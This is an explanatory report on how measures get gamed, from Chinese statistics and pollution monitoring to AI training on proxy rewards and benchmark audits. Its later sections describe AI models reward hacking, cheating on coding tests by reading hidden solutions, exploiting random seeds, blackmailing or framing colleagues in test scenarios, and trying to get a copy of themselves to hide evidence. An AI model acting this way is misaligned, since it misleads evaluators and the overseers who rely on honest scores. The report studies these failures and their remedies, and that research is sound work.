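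In their second method, Chen and colleagues predict local output after 2008 from indicators that are harder for local officials to manipulate, such as electricity use, rail freight, foreign trade and the brightness of lights seen from satellites. They base the predictions on how these indicators were related to output before 2008, and again find that the official figures are too high. The adjustments from the two methods are closely correlated across provinces.

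This agreement makes the finding more credible, but both methods have weaknesses. Tax revenue can lag behind output if collection becomes less strict. Electricity use and freight can track output less closely as an economy moves from industry towards services. The second method also starts from local figures that already exceeded the national total, so it can detect only an increase in exaggeration.

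Incentives don't explain the whole pattern either. In the mid-1990s, the provinces together reported 4 to 6 per cent less output than the bureau did, even though growth was already important to officials' careers. The gap reversed around 2003, so something else must have changed then, such as the intensity of the pressure or the quality of the data.

### Limits on accidental deaths

In 2004, China gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths, including separate ones for different kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling could damage officials' chances of promotion. In a 2017 study, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that the number of reported totals dropped sharply just above the ceilings. As with ambulance response times, this suggests that some officials manipulated the figures.

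Reported deaths fell more in provinces that gave city officials their own incentives. Incentives may work better when they reach the people who inspect mines and manage traffic, or they may make those people more willing to hide deaths. The reported figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Fisman and Wang also looked for a ratchet effect. One year's deaths helped to determine the next year's ceiling, so a province that was comfortably below its limit had a reason to report more deaths to keep the next limit high. They found no evidence that provinces did this. Officials may have been reluctant to report extra deaths because their superiors wanted fewer of them.

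### Pollution before and after automatic monitoring

Air pollution is a better test, because China changed how it collected the data at different times in different cities. Local officials used to have considerable control over the readings. The government then introduced automatic monitoring as part of its "war on pollution".

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM₁₀, small airborne particles, just before and just after each new monitoring system started. Real pollution depends on traffic, factories and the weather, so it should not jump on the day the system changes. Reported pollution rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the estimates showed an increase in more than 70 per cent of cities, and 33 of these increases were statistically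 significant. Under-reporting therefore seems to have been widespread.

New instruments can give different readings from old ones even when nobody has cheated, which could account for part of the jump. But this is less likely to explain why Greenstone and colleagues found that the jump tended to be larger in poorer cities. The jump was also larger where pollution had been worse. That fits manipulation, since officials there had more to hide, but it also fits an old instrument that missed a fixed share of the particles.

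The false readings affected people outside the scheme. After automation, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. Before automation, some people presumably went without protection because the official figures made the air look cleaner than it was.

### Days without a monitor

Under the Clean Air Act, many American monitoring stations measured particles only once every six days, on a schedule that local governments and companies could look up. In a 2021 study, Eric Zou used satellite data to compare the air around these stations on monitored and unmonitored days. Because the cycle is six days rather than seven, both groups include the same mix of days of the week over time.

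The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, although the average difference was under 2 per cent. Zou attributes this to efforts to cut pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more public warnings about air quality on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

Unlike the Chinese readings before automation, the American ones could be accurate for the days they covered. The cuts in pollution on those days were also real and presumably good for residents. But regulators used the monitored days to judge all the others, and so thought the air was slightly cleaner than it was. Monitoring every day would solve this. A secret, random schedule would also help, for the same reason as Bentham's unpredictable examinations, and would need no extra measurements.

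## Experiments that train AI systems on imperfect rewards

Zou could compare monitored with unmonitored days only because satellites had recorded both. Researchers who train AI systems can plan such a comparison in advance. They train a system on a proxy reward and separately score its answers with a gold reward that isn't used in training. If the proxy keeps rising and the gold reward doesn't, the system is raising its score without giving better answers. Unlike researchers studying the Soviet economy, they can also repeat the training with only the reward changed.

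### Two ways to raise a score

Researchers call the system being trained the *policy*. In most of the experiments below, the policy is a language model that answers written requests, and the proxy is a reward model trained on comparisons between answers.

The simplest way to get higher scores is *best-of-n selection*. The policy writes n answers to the same request, and the researcher keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The policy doesn't change, so the method can only select answers it would sometimes have given anyway. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and after hundreds of adjustments the policy may write answers it would almost never have written at the start.

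The usual measure of how far the answers have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If every answer it now gives is twice as likely as before, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for the best of 4 answers and 4.5 for the best of 256.

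A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so developers often subtract a penalty from the proxy reward that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. At a penalty of 0.005 per unit of divergence, a policy that has drifted by 100 units loses half a point of reward per answer.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation continues. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the gold reward instead. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices between pairs of answers, then used these smaller models as proxies.

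The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the starting model followed these curves:

- best-of-n selection: d(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β·ln d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation erodes the improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 under best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives a gain of only 1.16, even though the chosen answers have higher proxy scores. According to the formulas, the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence of the peak under best-of-n selection, and at about seven times under reinforcement learning.

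Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then fitted an experiment with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. The drift penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't produce better answers at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

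Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects for luck as much as for quality, so each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, and quality still rises. For quality to fall, the errors must not be normally distributed, or high proxy scores must come from answers that are worse. This is why Baker's distinction between a noisy measure and a distorted one matters here.

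More data raises the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40 per cent. A developer should therefore allow more divergence when the reward model has learned from more data, but not in proportion to the data.

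### How much of the gain is real

*Rent*, in economics, is income that someone collects without producing anything of matching value. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, apply the idea to training. They put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, and define the rent of an answer as its proxy reward minus its gold reward. Their *capture index* is the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward doesn't back:

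**capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)**

Suppose training raises the proxy reward by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.2. The index is 1 − 1.2/2.0, or 0.4, so 40 per cent of the apparent improvement is rent. If the proxy then rises by another 0.5 and the gold reward doesn't change, the index reaches 0.52. An index above 1 would mean that the answers were worse than before training.

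Wang, Du and colleagues trained small policies from two openly available model families, Qwen and Llama. They trained each policy separately with a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model, and repeated every combination three times. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the capture index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. They attribute the difference to the weaker Llama starting model, which they think had less real quality to gain.

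The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. In one run it peaked at step 370 and stayed flat, while the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. Across the main runs, the gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The researchers attribute this to the drift penalty, which Gao and colleagues had set to zero in most of their experiments. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few single runs with other penalties, but the gold reward did fall further in the run with the weakest penalty.

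A plateau like this is less of a problem than a collapse, but a developer who watches only the proxy reward still can't tell that the last third of the training achieved nothing.

Better-trained reward models allowed less rent. With best-of-64 selection, the average capture index was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. Reward models also slightly overrated answers from models in their own family, by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but policies did not extract more rent from a related reward model as optimisation continued.

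### What each reward model paid for

The Qwen and Llama reward models used in the reinforcement learning each agreed with the gold reward on 79.8 per cent of the comparisons set aside for testing, but they produced policies with almost opposite faults.

To find these faults, the researchers asked 300 questions about things that do not exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The honest response is to say that the item can't be verified. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

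| Policy | Reward model in training | Invented details about nonexistent things | Factual questions left unanswered | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting model) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | None (starting model) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

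Policies trained on the Qwen reward model nearly always invented an answer, while those trained on the Llama reward model mostly stopped answering and typically explained how to look the answer up. Neither reward model could check facts, but the Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details and the Llama model to displays of diligence. Similarly, the hospitals that Dafny studied upcoded most where the payment for it had risen most.

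The starting models already invented details in 83 and 95 per cent of cases, so the Qwen reward model strengthened an existing tendency. The change under the Llama reward model was much larger and harder to predict. Before training, the Llama reward model scored invented details no higher than honest uncertainty in the Qwen policy's answers, but up to 0.56 standard deviations higher in the Llama policy's. Comparing only those two kinds of answer would have suggested that the Llama policy would keep inventing details, but it learned a third kind, deflection, which also scored well.

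To measure how much formatting contributed to the additional rent, the researchers removed headings, bullet points and similar features from the answers and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the additional rent in the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model, but at most 4 per cent under the Llama reward model. Longer answers were associated with 14 to 30 per cent, depending on the combination of policy and reward model, though this share overlaps with that of formatting and length may not have caused it.

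In some versions of the factual questions, the user suggested a wrong answer. Replies that adopted it earned about the same proxy reward as replies that didn't, but their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower, so they carried a lot of rent. Training increased the faults that raised the score, but it left this tendency to follow the user almost unchanged because agreeing earned no extra proxy reward. The researchers expect that flattery would grow under a reward model that favoured it, but they did not test this.

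### Random checks and fines

An owner who can't inspect every shirt can inspect some and fine the worker for bad ones. Wang, Du and colleagues tried the equivalent on the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model. Each answer had a set probability of being inspected. An inspected answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, and was fined if its rent exceeded a tolerance. They varied the probability and the rate of the fine together so that the expected fine stayed the same. For example, if an answer's rent is 0.5 above the tolerance, a 2 per cent chance of a fine of 25 and a 20 per cent chance of a fine of 2.5 both give an expected fine of 0.5.

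The gold reward was now part of the training, so it could no longer serve as a neutral test. The main outcome was instead how often two other AI models preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Training | Answers checked | Judges' preference for trained policy | Capture index | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 | 424 |
| Rare checks, severe fines | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 | 479 |
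| Intermediate checks and fines | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 | 416 |
| Frequent checks, mild fines | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 | 504 |
| Checks without fines | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 | 423 |
| Targeted checks | 8% | 73.1% | 0.05 | 470 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 | 525 |
| Length penalty, no checks | 0% | 60.4% | 0.60 | 152 |
| Lower of two reward models, no checks | 0% | 61.4% | 0.22 | 728 |

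(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Frequent checks with mild fines worked better than rare checks with severe fines. Most of the improvement came as the check rate rose from 2 to 5 per cent, and quadrupling the rate after that added little. Rare severe fines halved the capture index but hardly improved the answers. The index fell mainly because the policy earned less proxy reward that was not backed by quality, which lowers the index even when quality stays the same.

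Human offenders may respond more to frequent checks because they ignore small risks, but the reason here is probably how reinforcement learning works. It adjusts the policy after each batch of answers, and when a few answers receive a huge fine, they dominate the adjustment. The checks also added some gold reward to the training, which could have helped even without fines. At a 5 per cent checking rate, gold reward alone added 1.4 percentage points and gold reward with fines added 4.3, so fines seem to account for most of the gain at that rate. The researchers did not run this comparison at 20 per cent.

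Targeted checks selected answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama reward model did. Per check, they improved the answers about as much as random checks did. However, the policy could avoid targeted checks by keeping the gap between the two scores below the threshold. The researchers looked for a pile-up just below the threshold, like the one in the hospital waiting times, and found 3.7 per cent more answers there than expected. The difference from random checks, which have no threshold, was not statistically significant, and the share of answers checked rose above the planned 5 per cent. Any avoidance of checks was therefore small.

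The judges rated two common remedies worse than no remedy. A penalty on length produced short answers and a higher capture index. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which examined methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, also found that correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and might have worsened it. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a penalty on length removes some quality along with the padding.

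The other remedy scored each answer by the lower of two reward models' ratings, so that a policy would have to exploit errors in both. The evidence against it is mixed, because the judges preferred the answers from unchecked training, but the gold reward was slightly higher for the remedy's answers. There were also only two runs, and their results were quite different.

The gold reward and the judges are themselves AI models. They agreed on about 86 per cent of test comparisons, but they could share errors, and no person checked for these. The policies and proxies also had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. Larger policies might find other ways to score well, though larger reward models might leave fewer ways to do so.

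### Legal answers without an answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately used a much cruder proxy than a learned reward model, which is at least meant to assess the whole answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for how long its answers were and how many citations and legal terms they contained, whether or not they were correct.

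The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so its average did not reveal that the model had almost stopped answering. On 320 test questions, the model went from 50 per cent correct, 40 per cent wrong and 10 per cent unanswered to 7 per cent correct, 4 per cent wrong and 89 per cent unanswered. Its average true reward was 0.10 before training and 0.035 after.

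The instructions required the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and responses were cut off at 256 tokens. The proxy still rewarded length beyond that limit. By the end of training, the model was using all 256 tokens, which often left no room for the answer. This is an unusually literal case of effort substitution, because the rewarded text took up space needed for the unrewarded answer.

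Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention and argue that not answering is the best response to such a proxy. Under their assumptions, though, adding an answer at the end of a text doesn't change its score, so only the space limit gives the model a reason to leave the answer out. The limit may also have cut the model off before it reached an answer, and Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether this happened. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help them find out. They trained the model only once and with a very poor proxy, so the result shows what can happen but not what usually does.

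One of the researchers' warning measures also failed. It was meant to score how lawyerly an answer looked, regardless of whether it was correct, but the score depended almost entirely on length, so it reached its maximum as soon as the answers filled the available space.

### Scoring answers against a checklist

A more careful approach scores answers against a checklist, or *rubric*, for each request. An AI model called the verifier checks which items an answer satisfies, and the policy earns points for each. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. A panel of three more capable models provided the gold reward.

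The researchers tracked the items for which a policy had begun to earn credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent for medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent for scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. In a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the end.

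The verifiers tended to give undeserved credit in the same few ways. If an item required an answer to give a dose and warn about an interaction, for instance, a verifier might award the credit for the dose alone. It might also credit a claim that the answer only implied, or a statement on the right topic that made a different point. The strong verifier made far fewer mistakes, but the proportions of each kind were similar.

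The checklists had a separate problem that better verification did not solve. AI judges using the checklist preferred even a policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model, but those rating the answers as a whole preferred the original. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and concision declined. The checklists mainly rewarded an answer for including things, so padding and extra errors did little to lower its score. This fits the theoretical model of Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, in which a policy neglects whatever its evaluator doesn't measure. The finding would be stronger if doctors and scientists, not only AI judges, had compared the same answers.

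### Flaws that training did not exploit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in the reward for a small Qwen model to find out which ones a model learns to exploit. They scored answers with an ordinary AI judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a specific layout. The researchers tested each feature in training on general instructions and in training on health questions.

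The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases. It did not learn to add blessings when following general instructions, or to use the specified layout in health answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that both behaviours were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover, and that longer training might have changed the outcome.

In the other six cases, the exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when the feature was initially more common in successful answers relative to unsuccessful ones. Blessings in health answers, for example, were about equally common in both, and their exploitation began at step 68. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and its exploitation began only after step 450. A likely reason is that training on real quality also reinforces the habits that accompany it, so a policy finds a bonus sooner if good answers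 already tend to earn it. With only six cases, this pattern is plausible but not established.

The damage also varied with the flaw. The starting model scored 42.8 on a public test of health answers, and training without a planted flaw raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1. Models trained with bonuses for particular words or blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting model, even while exploiting the reward.

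A policy that explores too little can also miss the behaviour its designers want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play simple grid games that give a visible reward and keep a hidden score for what the designers intended. In one game, a boat is supposed to complete laps, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over the same tile. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the visible reward and the hidden score in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models quickly settled on a strategy that earned a reasonably high reward, and so never found the intended one.

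### Misbehaviour beyond the task

In all these experiments the harm stays within the work that the reward covers, but a policy that learns to cheat on one task may also behave worse on others. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that had learned to exploit programming tests went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the central part of that work with an openly available 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

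Researchers gave AI models 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that a correct solution would fail. The instructions hinted that the models could cheat by making the program quit before the tests ran or by writing in the expected results for each test. After 24 rounds of reinforcement learning, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

Jose and Stastny then put the models in invented situations unrelated to programming. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system to monitor it. In another, a model that assisted with trading could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. Misbehaviour increased as models learned to cheat on the tests, but not in runs where they never learned to.

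Two changes reduced the wider misbehaviour. One was to repair the tests so that cheating no longer worked. The other, called *inoculation prompting*, was to leave the tests broken and state in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. Models trained this way still cheated on the tests, but in unrelated situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends partly on whether the training presents cheating as a violation.

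Changing the model's apparent beliefs beforehand did not have the same effect. Jose and Stastny first trained some models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described such cheating as a helpful way to find faults in tests. These models then spoke favourably of it, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, they misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, with average scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated approval of cheating therefore poorly predicted how the later training would affect it.

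The experiment had only four or five runs of each kind, and other AI models decided what counted as misbehaviour. The training also made cheating far more rewarding than usual, since honest work could not pass. Jose and Stastny report that another team repeated the 2025 work with different models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Repairing the tests is therefore the safer remedy when developers know they are broken.

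## Gaming observed in AI evaluations and leaderboards

Developers and outside testers compare finished AI models on *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Both the model and its developer can game a benchmark. The model can pass a task without doing what the designers wanted to test. It gains nothing from the evaluation itself, but it may keep habits from training in which passing similar tests earned reward, as in the experiments on imperfect rewards. The developer, whose reputation depends partly on the score, can choose which models to submit and which results to publish.

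### One model, three scores

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures an AI model's *50% time horizon*, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the result depended on how it treated the runs in which the model had cheated (METR, 2026).

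| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a method that the task disallowed. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of its figures for the model's performance as robust.

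How a tester scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are ten that would each take a person 16 hours, and a model solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, so its horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so its horizon is beyond the longest task and the tester has to extrapolate. If the tester discards the six runs, the model has solved two tasks out of four, which puts the horizon at 16 hours, but one different result would have changed the success rate to 25 or 75 per cent. METR also had too little data after discarding cheating runs, with none left for several of its most informative long tasks.

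None of the three treatments shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting every task on which it cheated as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have solved some of them honestly. Discarding those tasks can overstate its ability if the model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information.

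### Passes that models did not earn

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated at a rate of 30.4 per cent on one set of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another (cited in Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*). One possible reason for the difference is that the model could see how the scoring worked in the first set.

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI then carried out a much larger audit of 3,810 runs that had passed a task in one of five benchmarks. A program first scanned each run for warning signs, such as visits to outside websites. An AI model then read the run and judged whether the pass was legitimate, and a second model challenged the verdict. If the two disagreed, a third model decided.

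The researchers called a pass *unearned* if it did not reflect a real solution to the task. They called it a *violation* only if there was also evidence that the model had knowingly used a specific way around the task, and that this affected the score or was intended to. Other unearned passes often showed only that the checking was weak. In one, a model passed after writing seven working tests in a new file, although the marking scheme required them to be in an existing one.

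Most violations occurred on SWE-bench Pro, in which models change real software and hidden tests check the result. On comparable tasks, the share of passes involving a violation rose from 24 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73 per cent for its later model Fable 5, then fell to 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2 per cent for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The next table covers all the SWE-bench Pro tasks that the models attempted, and violations count as failures in its last column.

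| Model | Tasks attempted | Tasks passed | Passes with a violation | Remaining passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (three attempts per task) | 70 | 66 | 22 | 44 |
| Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 96 |

Fable 5 passed more tasks than Fable 5.1, but the order reverses if violations count as failures. Fable 5 might have solved more of them honestly if it had not found a shortcut. It committed a violation on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so it often cheated on tasks that its successor could mostly solve without cheating.

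The shortcut was usually to look up the official solution in a project's record of changes. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects, and the solution was often still available there. Of the 196 tasks with violations across all five benchmarks, 138 were in SWE-bench Pro. On the other four, no model's violation rate on comparable tasks exceeded 13 per cent. A high rate therefore reflects the benchmark as much as the model.

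The declines in the latest models do not prove that those models behaved better, either. Luo and colleagues used existing records, and not all the models had the same access to project histories or the internet. The tasks were also not typical of SWE-bench Pro. Two of the OpenAI models passed all 104 of their tasks, whereas the best models pass about 80 per cent of the full public set.

### What the model intended

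Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs to check the AI judges. They agreed on 31, and the judges' labels matched theirs on all of these. This is encouraging, but the 31 were presumably the clearer cases, and 39 runs are only 1 per cent of the total.

Intent is the hardest part to judge. In one violation, the model asked for the "verbatim" source of the official test file and then reproduced it. It clearly meant to get the file, but it may not have understood that this was against the rules. In an ordinary job, it would be sensible for a programmer to look up how someone else had fixed the same bug. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so some cheating may reflect unclear instructions.

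A clearer case comes from a programming contest where the outcome depended partly on chance. GPT-5.6 Sol discovered that a meaningless change to its program would alter the random numbers. It tried a series of such changes and kept the one with the best results, which were due to luck rather than any improvement in the program.

A model's attempts to learn how it is scored can also have consequences outside a benchmark. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents behind a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

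Auditors can count only the cheating they detect. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. The judges found no violations by GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Pro, which could mean that it behaved honestly, had no access to the solutions, or cheated in ways the judges missed. Even if the judges missed nothing, a model that cheats on 3 per cent of tasks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no violations in 96 passes.

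### Repairing a benchmark

Once auditors know how a model cheated, they can try to fix the task so that the cheat no longer works. Luo and colleagues did this for three tasks. After each fix, they repeated the recorded cheat to confirm that it failed, then had models attempt the task again and audited any new passes.

The second step was necessary in one task, where the researchers had blocked access to protected material through the project's history. Repeating the original commands retrieved nothing, but another copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the files, and one of seven fresh attempts found it. After the researchers deleted that copy, no further attempt reached the material, and one passed legitimately.

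A repaired task must also still be solvable. Three models had completed a robotics task by downloading an existing description of the robot, each from a different source. Blocking individual addresses would have achieved little, so the researchers cut off internet access. In three fresh attempts per model, only Fable 5 succeeded, and only once. It worked out the robot's joints from the supplied geometry, as the designers had intended. If every attempt had failed, the researchers could not have told from these attempts whether the repaired task was hard or impossible.

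These repairs worked against the models that Luo and colleagues tested, in a small number of attempts. A more capable model might find another way around them, so the researchers recommend auditing benchmarks repeatedly. These audits could take a lot of work, because someone has to examine successful runs as well as failures.

### Tests that reward the wrong thing

A benchmark can also give misleading scores when no model has cheated. SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems, was once a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent.

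The most common fault was that tests required details missing from the instructions. One problem involved writing a program to read a certain kind of annotation. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions did not give that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the instructions did not mention.

OpenAI chose 138 problems that were difficult for o3, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than the 59.4 per cent found among them. Still, those 82 faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

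A model can pass a coding benchmark built from public software projects by remembering the original solutions, because many AI developers train on those projects. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested on one such benchmark could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The benchmark therefore rewarded memory as well as skill, and a model that was better at programming but had never seen the fixes could score lower.

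Neither a faulty test nor a pass on one is by itself evidence of gaming. Public code can enter a model's training data without anyone intending to raise a score, and a model that recalls a function's name may not be trying to get around anything. Deliberately training a model on the answers would be gaming, but the audit did not establish that any developer had done so.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, while a separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken, which could be an underestimate because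 the closer reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

Some of these faults cause good work to fail, while others let incomplete work pass. The engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the AI agents found them in 4.1 per cent. The best result on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the later score must have come from broken ones. Some of those passes may have been lucky guesses about unstated requirements, and others incomplete solutions.

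Some solutions to SWE-bench Pro tasks may have been copied. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models took solutions from project histories. OpenAI's four main categories of fault do not include this problem, and rewriting the tests and instructions would not fix it.

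### Choosing which model to publish

Developers can improve their public rankings even when their models don't cheat. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model before publishing a score for one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

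This resembles best-of-n selection, but among models instead of answers. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. A rival that submits one equally good model does not get this advantage.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the real leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

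The leaderboard's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the best of several scores is exploiting that random error.

LMArena has a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that any such figure depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions' scores would vary. It estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this advantage disappears as users continue to vote on the released model.

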